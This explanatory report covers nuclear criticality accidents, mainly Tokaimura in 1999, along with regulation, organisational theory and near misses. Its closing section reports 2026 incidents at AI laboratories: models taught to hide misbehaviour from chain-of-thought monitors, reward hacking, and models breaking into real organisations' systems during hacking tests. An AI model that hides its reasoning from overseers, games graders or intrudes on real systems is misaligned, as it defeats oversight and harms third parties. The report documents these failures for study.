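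To keep the reaction from restarting, workers used a fire engine to pump 17 litres of boric acid solution, a neutron absorber, into the tank through a long hose. JCO had no boric acid, so it had to come from another site ten kilometres away. The planned dose limit for the people draining the jacket was 100 millisieverts, and the highest dose was about 120.

### The workers and the public

The three workers' doses are in gray equivalents, each of which is roughly 100 rem.

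| Worker | Position | Estimated dose (gray equivalents) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouchi | Holding the funnel | 16 to 20 | Died after 82 days |
| Shinohara | Pouring the solution | 6 to 10 | Died after 210 days |
| Yokokawa | At a desk a few metres away | 1 to 4.5 | Left hospital after almost three months |

Ouchi lost consciousness within minutes and began to vomit. The radiation had severely damaged his and Shinohara's bone marrow, which makes blood cells. Doctors gave Ouchi stem cells from his sister's blood and gave Shinohara stem cells from umbilical cord blood.

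The nearest house was less than 200 metres from the building. At 15.00 the mayor of Tokaimura advised everyone within 350 metres to leave, and 161 people did. He had no guidance from the national or prefectural government, and the Nuclear Safety Commission later judged his decision correct. At 22.30 the prefecture advised about 310,000 people within ten kilometres to stay indoors, and it lifted this advice the next afternoon. The evacuated families returned on 2 October, after workers had piled sandbags around the building to block the remaining gamma rays.

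McLaughlin and colleagues describe Tokaimura as the first process accident to expose members of the public to measurable radiation. About 90% of the evacuated residents received less than 5 millisieverts, and none received more than 25. Almost all of the radiation they received came directly from the tank through the walls. The building's filters trapped radioactive particles, and the gases that escaped added little to anyone's dose.

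The evacuation probably reduced the dose to the people living closest substantially. Neutrons had made coins in nearby houses slightly radioactive. The World Nuclear Association's *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999*, an industry account, uses these coins to estimate that someone who stayed inside throughout would have received about 100 millisieverts from neutrons, at least four times the highest dose any resident actually received.

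### How the accident became "not credible"

JCO had supported its licence application with an analysis that concluded a criticality accident was not credible. Officials of the Science and Technology Agency told the American delegation that they had reviewed the analysis independently and agreed. The delegation thought this conclusion must have relied heavily on workers following the procedures and limits. A tank of this size could become critical with seven batches, so the conclusion was correct only if nobody ever put that many in.

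Because the agency accepted the analysis, it did not require an emergency plan for a criticality accident. JCO's gamma alarms were not part of a criticality alarm system, and the company had no equipment for stopping a reaction. Its officials told the delegation that workers learned the mass limits but were "not trained on consequences of criticality". The belief that the accident could not happen made it harder to handle and may have made it more likely, since workers had no way of knowing what the limits protected them from.

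Existing physics would have been enough to test the assumption. The tank was almost exactly as wide as the one in the fatal accident at Wood River Junction in 1964, which also involved an unlicensed procedure. Reports of that accident were about twenty years old when JCO obtained its licence.

The Nuclear Safety Commission found that the licence review had concentrated on equipment design and paid little attention to how people would use the equipment. The application did not adequately describe how workers would dissolve purified oxide and mix the solution, which was the job they were doing in 1999. A reviewer who had asked about this might have noticed that workers needed to mix 40 litres in a building limited to one 6.5-litre batch.

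Officials at the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute asked the American delegation how far a plant must prepare for workers who follow no rules at all. The delegation answered that plants should train workers properly and make sure they understand the reasons for the rules. A better answer is the delegation's recommendation, reported by Richardson, that no analysis should conclude that an accident is incredible if the conclusion relies significantly on what workers do. By that standard, JCO would have had to replace the tank with a safer one or treat the accident as possible and install a proper alarm.

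### Training, pressure and inspection

The workers may have thought the whole order, 16.8 kilograms of uranium, was close to a limit they knew. They had years of experience with uranium enriched to 5%, for which the mass limit was 16 kilograms, and Clefs CEA reports that they applied this experience to the more enriched material. But 16 kilograms of 5% uranium contain 0.8 kilograms of uranium-235, about a quarter of the uranium-235 in the tank. JCO had not posted the limits for different enrichments where the workers could see them, and it had no criticality expert on site.

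Commercial pressure is harder to assess. JCO was losing business to foreign competitors and had cut staff. The Nuclear Safety Commission says it is difficult to see how JCO's efforts to become more efficient led to the accident, yet it presumes, with little evidence, that they had weakened employees' ethics. The shortcuts did save time and effort, but workers at a prosperous company might also have wanted to avoid using a tap ten centimetres above the floor.

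The rarity of the work probably mattered more. JCO had last made this solution in 1996, and managers paid less attention to the small building than to the main production lines. No supervisor was present on the day of the accident, according to the American delegation. Yokokawa led the team because he had the most experience, but he was not a manager.

Regulators had few chances to notice the changes. Japanese law apparently did not require periodic inspections of operating plants of this type. The Science and Technology Agency had carried out seven discretionary inspections at JCO since licensing, the last in 1992, a year before the building began to process uranium of this enrichment. An inspection in 1995 covered only a storage room. The agency began monthly patrols in 1998, and its inspectors visited the building twice, both times when it was not operating.

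More frequent inspections could have uncovered the buckets and the revised manual, both in use for years. They would probably not have caught the move to the precipitation tank, which happened the day before the accident. To prevent that, an inspector would have had to notice earlier that the manual allowed six or seven batches in one place and ask what would happen if workers put them in another vessel.

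### Who was to blame?

The IAEA sent a team to Tokaimura two weeks after the accident. The team preliminarily concluded that the accident seemed to have resulted "primarily from human error and serious breaches of safety principles". It had not set out to explain why the company and the regulator had allowed those breaches, and Japanese investigators were only beginning to enter the building.

The Japanese inquiry named the workers' overfilling of the tank as the direct cause, but also listed failures in the work procedure, supervision, technical management, business management, licensing and inspection. Its chairman said the accident itself was simple, since it came from breaking the rules, but that preventing a recurrence would be "by no means simple". He thought unclear responsibilities were one reason nobody had pointed out the danger.

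The inquiry's division of blame calls for caution because the Nuclear Safety Commission had set up the inquiry within its own organisation, and the government had consulted the commission before granting the licence in 1984. The chairman listed the commission among the bodies whose responsibilities were unclear. But the recommendations gave operators the primary responsibility for safety and the government a supporting role. They also included a larger staff and more independence for the commission.

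Independent critics in Japan wanted a fuller account. CNIC, a group that opposes nuclear power, subtitled its article on the criminal trial, *Judgement on JCO Criticality Accident*, "Missing Links still Remain". The trial dealt with JCO and its officials, so it could not decide whether the regulator should have approved the licence.

The evidence supports some blame at each level, but for different things. The workers broke a limit they had been taught, but they had not been taught why it mattered. Managers knew more and had more power to change the procedure, and they had already written a breach of the mass limit into the manual. The regulator did not know about the new procedure, but it had approved a tank that could become critical and agreed that nobody needed to prepare for a criticality accident. Discipline among the workers could have prevented the accident that day, but it would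 not have corrected the mistakes of the managers or the regulator.

### The trial and the reforms

On 3 March 2003 the Mito District Court fined JCO and gave six of its employees suspended prison sentences, but no regulator was on trial. The six included Yokokawa, the surviving worker, and the former head of the Tokai plant, who was also fined.

The inquiry's chairman had warned in 1999 that holding people too strictly responsible can lead them to cover things up, and that detailed manuals can discourage them from managing their own work. He thought the nuclear industry had yet to resolve these and other conflicts. JCO had a different problem, because even following its manual meant exceeding the licensed limit.

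Within three months of the accident, the government revised the nuclear regulation law to require periodic inspections of fuel plants and introduce a system for checking whether operators followed their safety rules. The Nuclear Safety Commission also wanted inspectors to arrive unannounced. In response to the failures of 30 September, the government passed a new law on nuclear emergencies, because Japan's existing plans had covered large releases from power stations and reprocessing plants but not a criticality accident at a fuel plant.

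The commission also urged Japan to give up what it called the "safety myth" of nuclear power and the idea of "absolute safety", and to assess risks instead. An operator that must treat an accident as possible, however unlikely, has a reason to buy a neutron detector and keep boric acid on site.

The government revoked JCO's licence in early 2000. The World Nuclear Association puts total compensation at about 13 billion yen. Insurance covered at most 1 billion yen, and JCO or its parent company, Sumitomo Metal Mining, had to pay the rest.

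The tank was kept as evidence during the court case. JCO then planned to dismantle it and dispose of it as radioactive waste. CNIC's *JCO Criticality Accident*, written five years after the accident, reports that the mayor wanted to preserve the site, while the village council supported dismantling the equipment and building a replica. CNIC sided with the mayor, arguing that people would otherwise forget the lessons of the accident and nobody could investigate its causes at the site again.

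## What the accidents have in common and where they differ

Tokaimura was the last of the 22 process accidents that McLaughlin and colleagues describe. Thirteen happened in Russia, seven in the United States, and one each in Britain and Japan. Half of them happened at two sites, seven at Mayak and four at Tomsk-7. Fourteen involved uranium and eight plutonium.

All but one of the accidents involved solutions or slurries. *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2006), a fact sheet from the American Nuclear Society's Nuclear Criticality Safety Division, explains that water and organic chemicals reduce the amount of material needed for criticality, and that liquids tend to leak and flow to unexpected places. Nine people died, all within about a metre of the accident. At least 36 people received significant doses, all within about five metres.

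McLaughlin and colleagues write that no accident happened in storage or transport, but this depends on what counts as storage. The 1953 accident at Mayak happened in a vessel that held solution between processing steps, and the 1978 accident at Tomsk-7 happened in a storage container. Workers were moving material both times. At the Idaho plant in October 1959, uranium solution was standing safely in a bank of narrow tanks until an operator turned on the mixing air too forcefully. The air pushed the solution over the top of a looped pipe and started a siphon. About 200 litres ran into a large waste tank, where it became critical.

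Thick shielding protected the Idaho staff from the burst, but radioactive material in the air gave one person a dose of 50 rem during the evacuation. McLaughlin and colleagues nevertheless say that accidents in shielded plants caused no doses above current occupational limits. The American annual limits are 5 rem for the whole body and 50 rem for the skin, so their statement is true only if most of this dose was beta radiation, which barely gets past the skin.

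### Testing the review's findings

McLaughlin and colleagues used simple hand calculations to check whether known physics could explain the accidents. They divided the mass of uranium-235 or plutonium in each vessel by a shape factor to get the mass of an equivalent sphere, then compared that with measured critical masses. In the 1959 Idaho accident, 30.9 kilograms of uranium-235 lay in a very shallow layer at the bottom of the tank. The shape factor was 25, so the equivalent sphere contained 30.9 ÷ 25 = 1.24 kilograms.

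The Novosibirsk accident could not be reconstructed, but 18 of the other 21 accidents agreed acceptably with the measurements. In the remaining three, the reported mass looked too small for a chain reaction. Neutron-reflecting material around the vessel could explain two of these, at Mayak in 1953 and 1960. The third happened at Tomsk-7 in 1961, when uranium collected in the oil of a vacuum pump. The measured uranium concentration in the oil was uncertain by 30 to 40%.

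*Systematics of Reconstructed Process Facility Criticality Accidents*, a conference paper on the 21 accidents before Tokaimura, explains that the method was rough because the published descriptions contain too little information to justify detailed modelling of the neutrons. The comparison would have revealed an unknown effect that halved the critical mass, but probably not one that changed it by a tenth. However, nothing in the accidents suggests such an effect.

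McLaughlin and colleagues attribute no accident to a criticality analyst's faulty calculation, but some plants had almost no one doing this work. At Mayak in 1953, one physicist worked on criticality safety part time. Other plants analysed the hazard but made mistakes unrelated to the nuclear physics. Idaho's 1974 safety analysis wrongly assumed that an accident would also require the scrub to stop flowing, and JCO's analysis relied on workers keeping to the limits.

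The finding about analysts also applies only to plants. Before the 1952 excursion at Los Alamos, two people independently made the same error in calculating how many uranium discs they could stack. The rules required a graph of the measurements, which would have shown that the last disc was too many, but nobody had drawn one.

McLaughlin and colleagues also call the human element the dominant cause of all 22 accidents. People design, maintain and run every plant, so this is hard to dispute but explains little. Operators did not always break the rules, and those at Mayak in 1957 and Windscale in 1970 followed them. McLaughlin and colleagues find that managers and regulators shared the responsibility in every case.

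The review describes equipment failure as at most a minor factor in all the accidents. Yet leaking valves contributed to the accidents at Y-12 in 1958 and Idaho in 1978, and elsewhere the review suggests that the Novosibirsk accident involved both complacency and the failure of a vessel. Whether a leaking valve counts as equipment failure or maintenance failure is partly a matter of definition.

No accident had a single cause, according to the review, but investigators who look closely at almost any event will find several causes. In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow points out that investigators blame the conditions they find after an accident without checking plants that had the same conditions but no accident. The review doesn't make that comparison either. McLaughlin and colleagues note that many accidents happened during non-routine work, but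 concede that there are too few cases for a strong conclusion. Such a conclusion would also require knowing how much of the plants' work was non-routine.

At least five of the six authors worked at institutions connected to the accidents. The three Russians worked at the institute that houses the regulator of the four Russian sites where process accidents happened, and two of the Americans worked at Los Alamos, which also had a fatal process accident. They call their reading of the lessons "necessarily subjective" because accident reports seldom record what operators were thinking. As criticality specialists, they may also be inclined to judge criticality analysts favorably. But they also criticized regulators, and the facts they describe support the narrower claim that the neutron physics was right.

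### What was missing

The table marks what was missing in 18 of the main cases. Most cases have more than one mark, and the marks are judgements based on the published accounts.

- **Correct data** means a correct measurement or calculation for the arrangement that people were handling.
- **Physical state** means knowing how much material was present, where it was and in what form.
- **Sound procedure** means one that would have prevented the accident even if someone made an ordinary slip.
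- **Outside oversight** means an effective check by a regulator. Accounts of the earlier Soviet accidents hardly mention regulators, so an empty cell there shows only a lack of evidence.

| Case | General theory | Correct data | Physical state | Sound procedure | Adherence to procedure | Outside oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1945 (experiment) | | | | • | | |
| Los Alamos, 1946 (experiment) | | | | • | | |
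| Mayak, 1953 | | | • | | • | |
| Mayak, 1957 | | | • | • | | |
| Mayak, January 1958 | | • | | | • | |
| Y-12, 1958 | | | • | • | | |
| Los Alamos, December 1958 | | | • | | • | |
| Mayak, 1960 | | | • | | • | |
| Tomsk-7, January 1963 | | | • | • | | |
| Wood River Junction, 1964 | | | • | • | • | • |
| Chelyabinsk-70, 1968 (experiment) | | • | | | • | |
| Mayak, 1968 | | | • | | • | |
| Windscale, 1970 | | | • | • | | |
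| Idaho, 1978 | | | • | • | • | |
| Tomsk-7, 1978 | | | • | | • | |
| Novosibirsk, 1997 | | | • | • | | • |
| Sarov, 1997 (experiment) | | • | | | • | |
| Tokaimura, 1999 | | | | • | • | • |

The theory column is empty. Castle Bravo, the bomb test whose designers overlooked a reaction in lithium-7, would have had a mark there.

People were wrong about the physical state in 12 of the 14 plant accidents in the table and in 20 of all 22. The 20 include the 1962 Hanford accident, where investigators never established exactly how plutonium solution got into the vessel that became critical.

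A typical case is the 1965 accident at Electrostal, near Moscow, where a vacuum system moved uranium oxide powder between hoppers. One of the two filters protecting the vacuum system was missing and the other was loose, so powder passed through and collected in a water vessel. The water had to be tested for uranium every shift, but nobody had taken a sample in the 12 days since the plant had switched to more enriched uranium. The vessel contained 56 kilograms of uranium when it became critical.

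### Experimenters and operators

In the data column, only accidents among specialists are marked. Experimenters could usually see what they were handling, but they misjudged its effect, copied a figure wrongly or let an object slip. Most operators knew less physics, and their problem was instead that the vessel did not contain what they thought it did.

The people handling the vessel knew roughly what was in it in only two of the plant accidents, at Mayak in January 1958 and at Tokaimura in 1999. Mayak's criticality specialists tipped a vessel holding a shallow layer of solution, and JCO's workers at Tokaimura poured solution into a wide tank. Neither group foresaw the effect of the liquid's shape. McLaughlin and colleagues think a weak understanding of criticality at all levels of JCO probably contributed to the accident there, but the Mayak specialists made much the same mistake despite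 their expertise.

If they had known more physics, the two operators at Mayak in 1953 might have recognised the accident and reported it, and JCO's workers might have taken the mass limit more seriously. But that knowledge would not have corrected the Mayak log, which left out five litres of plutonium solution.

### Explanations from the study of organisations

Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In a complex system, he argues, small failures can interact in ways that nobody anticipated. If the system is also tightly coupled, with little slack between steps, the failures spread before operators understand them. He calls such accidents normal because they are bound to happen eventually, even if rarely. He distinguishes them from the far more common accidents in which a component fails or someone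 makes a serious mistake, which he considers preventable.

Windscale best fits the theory in Perrow's *Normal Accidents*. Nobody had done anything seriously wrong, and the accident depended on an unexpected combination of trapped solvent, a deep bend in a pipe and a short-lived emulsion. The bend was a precaution against contamination, and Perrow argues that precautions can create new kinds of accident by making a system more complex.

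Most of the other plant accidents fit Perrow's theory badly. A chain reaction past prompt critical leaves no time to act, but staff had plenty of time to find the problem beforehand. Uranium solution leaked at Y-12 for more than twelve hours, water leaked into the scrub tank at Idaho for a month, and uranium settled in the tanks at Novosibirsk for years. By Perrow's distinction, these accidents were therefore preventable.

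Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow is too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy, which adds complexity. They prefer to remove hazards and simplify designs. Favourable geometry does both. A column too narrow to become critical does not depend on a correct log or laboratory result to stay subcritical, although someone still has to check that it keeps its shape.

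Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini and others have studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They attribute the success of these high-reliability organisations to agreement that safety comes first, constant training, learning from near misses, and backup for people and equipment. Idaho in 1978 and JCO in 1999 clearly lacked some of these, since Idaho had no working density alarm on its scrub and JCO had not taught its workers about the consequences of criticality. Windscale is harder to explain this way, because there had been no near miss to learn from.

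La Porte and Consolini describe high-reliability organisations as having "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". Dulac and colleagues reply that reducing risk is relatively easy when technical knowledge is complete, and hard in systems like the space shuttle, where it is not. The criticality accidents complicate this argument because specialists had nearly full knowledge of the physics, but plant staff often did not know what was in their vessels.

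Dulac and colleagues also object to judging reliability by how many times an organisation could have failed but did not. Such a count is especially misleading when material is building up. Staff at Novosibirsk could have counted as many as 3,000 transfers into the tanks in a decade without an accident, but the transfers were slowly bringing the tanks closer to criticality.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. According to Perrow, who is not a neutral judge, Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate. Sagan argued that group interests often keep organisations from learning, and later that extra safeguards can do more harm than good.

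The Idaho plant's three accidents support the point about learning. Investigators noted that operators were unfamiliar with the equipment in 1959 and again in 1961, and the operators' experience had fallen sharply in the two years before the 1978 accident. Out-of-date procedures contributed in both 1959 and 1978. Los Alamos is a counterexample, at least for its experiments. It moved them to remote control after Slotin's death, and none of its later excursions in critical assemblies injured anyone.

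In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examines why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 after years of damage to the seals in the shuttles' booster rockets. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until engineers and managers treated it as an ordinary risk, a process she calls the normalisation of deviance.

Something similar happened at Idaho before the 1959 accident. Radiation alarms sounded so often that staff had learned to wait for a second or third before leaving. At Wood River Junction, two operators had each washed 10 to 12 bottles of solvent in the wide tank in the days before Robert Peabody poured in the wrong bottle. JCO's managers wrote their shortcuts into a manual, but its workers had never learned what the limits protected them from, so they may have had no sense of danger to lose. Vaughan's account does not fit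 Mayak in 1957, where the operator followed the rules and had no warning to ignore, or Tomsk-7 in January 1963, where the main causes were a mistaken unit and a result from the wrong vessel.

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argues that managers look for cheaper ways to work and staff look for easier ones, and that together these pressures move everyday practice towards the boundary of safe operation. This can happen even if people have not become used to warnings. They may not know where the boundary is, and in a plant with several safeguards the boundary can be hard to see, because breaching one safeguard usually has no visible effect.

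This fits the shortcuts well. Mayak replaced mechanical cleaning with an acid rinse before the 1957 accident, and its experimenters abandoned slow draining in 1958. At Wood River Junction, an operator wanted to stop shaking heavy bottles by hand, and JCO's workers wanted to avoid an awkward tap. It fits Windscale less well, because the danger there could grow without any change in how people worked. At Novosibirsk, managers switched to more enriched uranium, but workers then followed a standard etching process for 13 years while uranium collected in the tanks.

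## How the accident rate fell

The pressure to work faster and more cheaply never went away, but process accidents became rare after the mid-1960s. McLaughlin and colleagues describe a first decade with no reported accident, a peak of about one a year in each of Russia and the United States around 1960, and a later rate of about one in ten years. Counting every country, their list gives six accidents in the 34 years after 1965, or one about every six years:

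| Period | Process accidents worldwide | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1952 | None reported | 0 |
| 1953–1957 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 1958–1965 | 14 | 1.75 |
| 1966–1999 | 6 | 0.18 |
| 2000–2026 | None reported | 0 |

McLaughlin and colleagues attribute the count of zero accidents in the early years to the small amounts of fissile material that plants then handled. The count may also be slightly too low. The two operators at Mayak in 1953 did not recognise a criticality accident when it happened in front of them, so an earlier one could have gone unnoticed.

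Tokaimura was still the last reported accident in October 2020, according to NCSD, the American Nuclear Society's criticality safety division, and no report of a later one has emerged since. If the rate of 1966 to 1999 had continued, about five more accidents would have been expected by the end of 2026, with a less than 1% chance of none. The rate therefore probably fell again after 1999. But a plant in a secretive weapons programme could have had an accident that outsiders don't know about, since they didn't learn of Mayak's first accident for some 40 years.

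### Shape and absorbers

Safety specialists distinguish engineered controls, which are physical features of the equipment such as favourable geometry, from administrative controls, which are rules people must follow, such as mass limits.

Before the 1953 accident, nearly all Soviet process vessels had an unfavourable shape, because wide vessels maximised production. By 1968 the plants had replaced more than 95% of them. This was expensive, because a pipe 15 centimetres across holds only about 18 litres per metre, and replacing a single 100-litre tank takes more than five and a half metres of it.

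Someone who understands neutrons has to work out the safe width of a narrow tank only once, whereas operators using a wide tank have to get the amount of fissile material right for every batch, for as long as the plant runs.

A narrow vessel offers protection only while the solution stays inside it. At Y-12 in 1958, workers drained safe storage tanks into an unsafe drum. Mayak's fatal accident of December 1968 happened after the plant had replaced almost all its wide vessels, because staff brought in another one for an improvised job. A vessel's shape and the enrichment of its contents can also change, as at Novosibirsk. McLaughlin and colleagues warn that enough narrow vessels standing close together can always become critical, so a specialist has to approve the spacing as well as the width.

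A plant that needs a wide tank can put a neutron absorber inside, commonly by packing the tank with borosilicate glass rings and letting the solution fill the gaps. The boron captures neutrons that would otherwise cause fissions. Staff have to inspect the rings because broken or settled glass can leave part of the tank unprotected. An absorber dissolved in the liquid is less dependable because someone has to remember to add it, and no one added it at Y-12.

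### Specialists, data and standards

According to McLaughlin and colleagues, managers accepted three large expenses after the early accidents: favourable geometry, new measurements of critical mass, and full-time criticality specialists, who set the limits and advise the operators.

Measurements let a plant look up how much uranium becomes critical at a given concentration and in a given shape. In the United States, people from the critical-experiment laboratories, who knew the danger first-hand, worked with plant experts to compile such data and advice on good practice in the *Nuclear Safety Guide*, beginning with the 1957 edition. Many of them later wrote the American national standards, now the ANS-8 series, and then international ones.

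The standards cover procedures, signs and labels as well as physics. ANS-8.1, the basic standard, requires that procedures specify every quantity they are meant to control and that signs in the work area show the limits. ANS-8.19, on management, requires labels that identify the material and give its limits. With the right label on a container, an operator does not have to rely on memory or the previous shift for this information.

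ANS-8.1 also contains the double contingency principle, under which a process should have enough margin that at least two unlikely, independent changes must occur before an accident is possible. Suppose a vessel's limit is less than half its critical mass. An operator who loads a second batch by mistake has made one unlikely change, and the vessel is still subcritical.

The requirement that contingencies be independent is hard to apply, because one underlying cause can defeat several checks at once, as at Idaho in 1978. At Tokaimura it took almost six extra batches to make the tank critical, but all of them followed from a single decision to mix the whole lot in that tank. The Tomsk-7 accident of January 1963, by contrast, required a tenfold error in a work order and then a laboratory result for the wrong vessel, and those errors do seem to have been independent. But copying a number wrongly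 is not rare, and requiring two contingencies makes an accident much less likely only if each of them is rare.

All these measures depend on having enough people to apply them. Los Alamos began losing its criticality specialists in 2012, and within 18 months it had two full-time and two part-time analysts, plus three part-time subcontractors. It had calculated that it needed 17. These figures come from a staff review that Winokur (2013) sent to the US energy secretary as chairman of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that oversees American nuclear weapons sites. The board's staff found that 110 of the 419 fissile material operations in the laboratory's plutonium building had no criticality safety evaluation, and that operators typically worked without written procedures. Container labels usually gave only a tracking number and the type of material. The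 laboratory's director had paused work in the building on 27 June 2013, less than three weeks before Winokur's letter.

### Alarms

A criticality alarm reduces the harm from an accident but not the accident rate, since it sounds only once a reaction has begun. Detectors pick up the radiation and set off the alarm, and everyone leaves by a route they have practised, without stopping to find out what happened. Most of the people who died in plants were so close that the first burst was enough to kill them. The alarm protects people a few metres further away, and anyone who would otherwise walk back in during a later burst.

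McLaughlin and colleagues want plants to install radiation readouts for the areas staff would evacuate, so people can tell from a safe place whether a reaction is continuing. They also say nobody should go back in, except perhaps to save a life, until specialists understand the reaction and have approved a plan. But they question whether immediate evacuation makes sense at plants where heavy shielding already protects the staff.

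### Learning or less work?

Plants may have had fewer accidents partly because they did less work, although this is hard to test without published production figures. Less work could explain some of the fall in the United States, which stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964, the year of the Wood River Junction accident.

Lower production is a poor explanation for the fall in Soviet accidents. The Soviet Union kept making highly enriched uranium until the late 1980s, yet its plants went from eight accidents between 1958 and 1965 to two in the following 22 years. For lower production alone to account for that, the amount of risky work would have had to shrink by about nine-tenths while the country was still building up its arsenal. The plants replaced their wide vessels during the same period, which is a much more plausible cause. It also fits the later accidents, since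 none of the six after 1965 happened in a solution vessel that still had favourable geometry.

The effect of the other remedies is harder to measure because they arrived at about the same time. NCSD, which belongs to the society that publishes the ANS-8 standards, credits those standards first, along with better hazard assessment, sturdier design, oversight and the sharing of lessons. The first national standards appeared only in the mid-1960s, when the American run of accidents was ending, so they can hardly have started the decline, though they may have helped to sustain it.

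### Near misses since Tokaimura

Because there are no accidents to count, regulators' records of near misses are the best evidence of how well the controls work. Three American cases stand out.

On 6 March 2006 about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee, which makes fuel for the US Navy. The NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* explains that workers had drained some filters to move an unused glovebox, but had not resealed the system tightly. During the next transfer, solution ran into the glovebox and out through its drains onto the floor, which contained an elevator pit. The whole transfer involved more than enough solution to become critical, which could have happened in the glovebox or the pit. The NRC thought a criticality accident would probably have killed at least one worker or made them acutely ill.

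Workers had already reported a yellowish liquid in the glovebox several times. Their supervisors assumed it was natural uranium left over from testing the equipment and did not investigate fully. Afterwards the company removed the glovebox and filled the pit with concrete, an engineered control that needs no further attention.

The public did not hear about the spill for more than a year. CBS News reports that the NRC had sealed its documents about Nuclear Fuel Services and another naval fuel company, including more than 1,740 from its public archive. The NRC (2007) released papers on the spill that July, after the Associated Press had reported on the policy.

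The second case, at Los Alamos, is better known and was probably less dangerous. On 11 August 2011 a worker wanted a photograph of eight newly cast plutonium rods. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Occurrence Report* (2011), he was not authorised to work in the glovebox that held them, and he saw the posted limits but did not read them. He took the rods out of their canisters and put all eight together, although the limits required two separate groups of four. He then used the metal bar meant to keep the groups apart to prop up some of the rods.

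The worker had held a certificate to handle fissile material since 2007, but he normally dealt with very small quantities and had never seen a dividing bar like this one. A week earlier he had watched the same plutonium being cast, when it was all in one place, so he saw no harm in putting it together again. A colleague who came in realised that something was wrong and told him to put the rods back. This was another mistake, because the rules required everyone to stop, stand at least 15 feet (4.6 metres) away and wait for specialists. Moving the rods by hand could have made matters worse. The specialists took about 40 minutes to arrive after the call, partly because they did not know where their vehicle was parked in a three-storey car park.

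The Center for Public Integrity's *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017) made the photograph famous. It says the rods were on a table, but the laboratory's report says they were on the floor of the glovebox. "Near-disaster" overstates the official evidence. The laboratory's report doesn't estimate how close the rods came to criticality, and the same metal had been held together safely during casting, though in a different arrangement. The evidence does show that one person could defeat several controls in a few minutes without noticing.

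The laboratory responded with a tougher certification process that included an exam, a practical demonstration and an oral board (Broderick and Davis, *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending December 23, 2011*, 2011). The improvement may not have lasted. Winokur's staff counted 15 breaches of criticality rules in the plutonium building in the first half of 2013, as many as in all of 2012. A higher count can also result from closer checking, but outside overseers had found six of the 15.

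In 2007, after the board's staff raised concerns, the contractor running Los Alamos determined that the authorised loading of some plutonium storage rooms could have made them critical, so an accident would not have required anyone to break a rule.

At Westinghouse's fuel plant near Columbia, South Carolina, uranium slowly built up in a scrubber that cleaned the air from several processes. The scrubber had a limit of 29 kilograms of uranium. In May 2016 workers cleaning it found about 197 kilograms of material in the inlet but believed it contained little uranium, and the scrubber went back into service. Early test results suggested that the material contained more, but nobody followed them up properly until July, when a further analysis showed 87.5 kilograms of uranium, three times the limit. The plant restarted the scrubber again on 20 July without checking the rest of the vessel, where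 workers later found another 255 kilograms of material, enough to exceed the limit there too.

*Nuclear Regulatory Commission Augmented Inspection Team Report No. 70-1151/2016-007* (2016) traces this to an untested assumption in the plant's safety evaluation that only minor amounts of uranium would collect in the scrubber. The inspectors found no other control that would have prevented criticality. The company was supposed to inspect and clean the scrubber every year, but it reported that the last extensive clean-out was in 2009 (NRC, 2016). Even a thorough annual cleaning might not have been enough, because about five kilograms of uranium collected in the six weeks after the May clean-out, and at that rate the scrubber would reach its limit in about 35 weeks. The company began cleaning the inlet every six weeks. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues order to Westinghouse fuel facility*,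 the NRC issued an order but no fine because of the commitments Westinghouse had made.

In April 2026 the same plant reported a possible problem much faster, notifying the NRC within a day that uranium might be collecting in a cooling-water drain. It withdrew the report after inspecting the pipe with a camera and analysing the flow. The WISE Uranium Project, which collects such notices, also lists a 2024 case involving Erwin. A customer found water, a moderator, in two packages designed to carry highly enriched uranium. A roof or pipe above the storage area had apparently leaked into them.

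### Proposed changes in 2026

In June 2026 the NRC proposed a rule called *Modernizing Materials Licensing*, which the agency described as "deregulatory", according to Power Magazine. Nuclear News' *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* (2026) lists more flexible hazard analysis and revised reporting requirements among the rule's main features. Some fuel production lines that the Department of Energy authorises for non-commercial use would not need an NRC licence under the usual rules for fissile material. If plants have to report fewer events, it will be harder to tell whether near misses are becoming more common.

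Some also oppose changes at the Department of Energy's own sites. In September 2026 a bipartisan committee of the legislature in New Mexico, where Los Alamos is located, unanimously approved letters of protest to the federal government. The committee objected to the rollback of safety requirements and the obstruction of independent oversight, according to nuclear-news' *New Mexico lawmakers warn of ‘urgent threat’ over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls* (2026).

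The NRC proposal would also let a plant go without a criticality alarm system if it can demonstrate that an accident is "not credible". This is reasonable for a plant that never has enough fissile material on site to become critical. But JCO had no alarm system at Tokaimura because it and its regulator had agreed that an accident there was "not credible", and Westinghouse's evaluation of its scrubber was wrong for years before anyone weighed the material inside. In the final rule, the NRC could adopt the test that the American delegation proposed after Tokaimura and reject any such claim that relies significantly on what workers do.

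## AI laboratories in 2026: known precautions that failed by mistake

In 2026 two AI developers reported mistakes that had defeated precautions they already understood. Google accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning, although researchers had warned that this teaches models to hide misbehaviour. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran hacking tests in the mistaken belief that they had no connection to the internet, and its models broke into real organisations' systems.

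### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many AI models work through a problem in writing before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is useful for safety because a person or a second model can read it and notice that the first model is planning to cheat. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, called this chance to monitor models a "fragile" opportunity.

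It is fragile partly because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Models sometimes find a shortcut that scores well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model may write code that passes a test but does not work.

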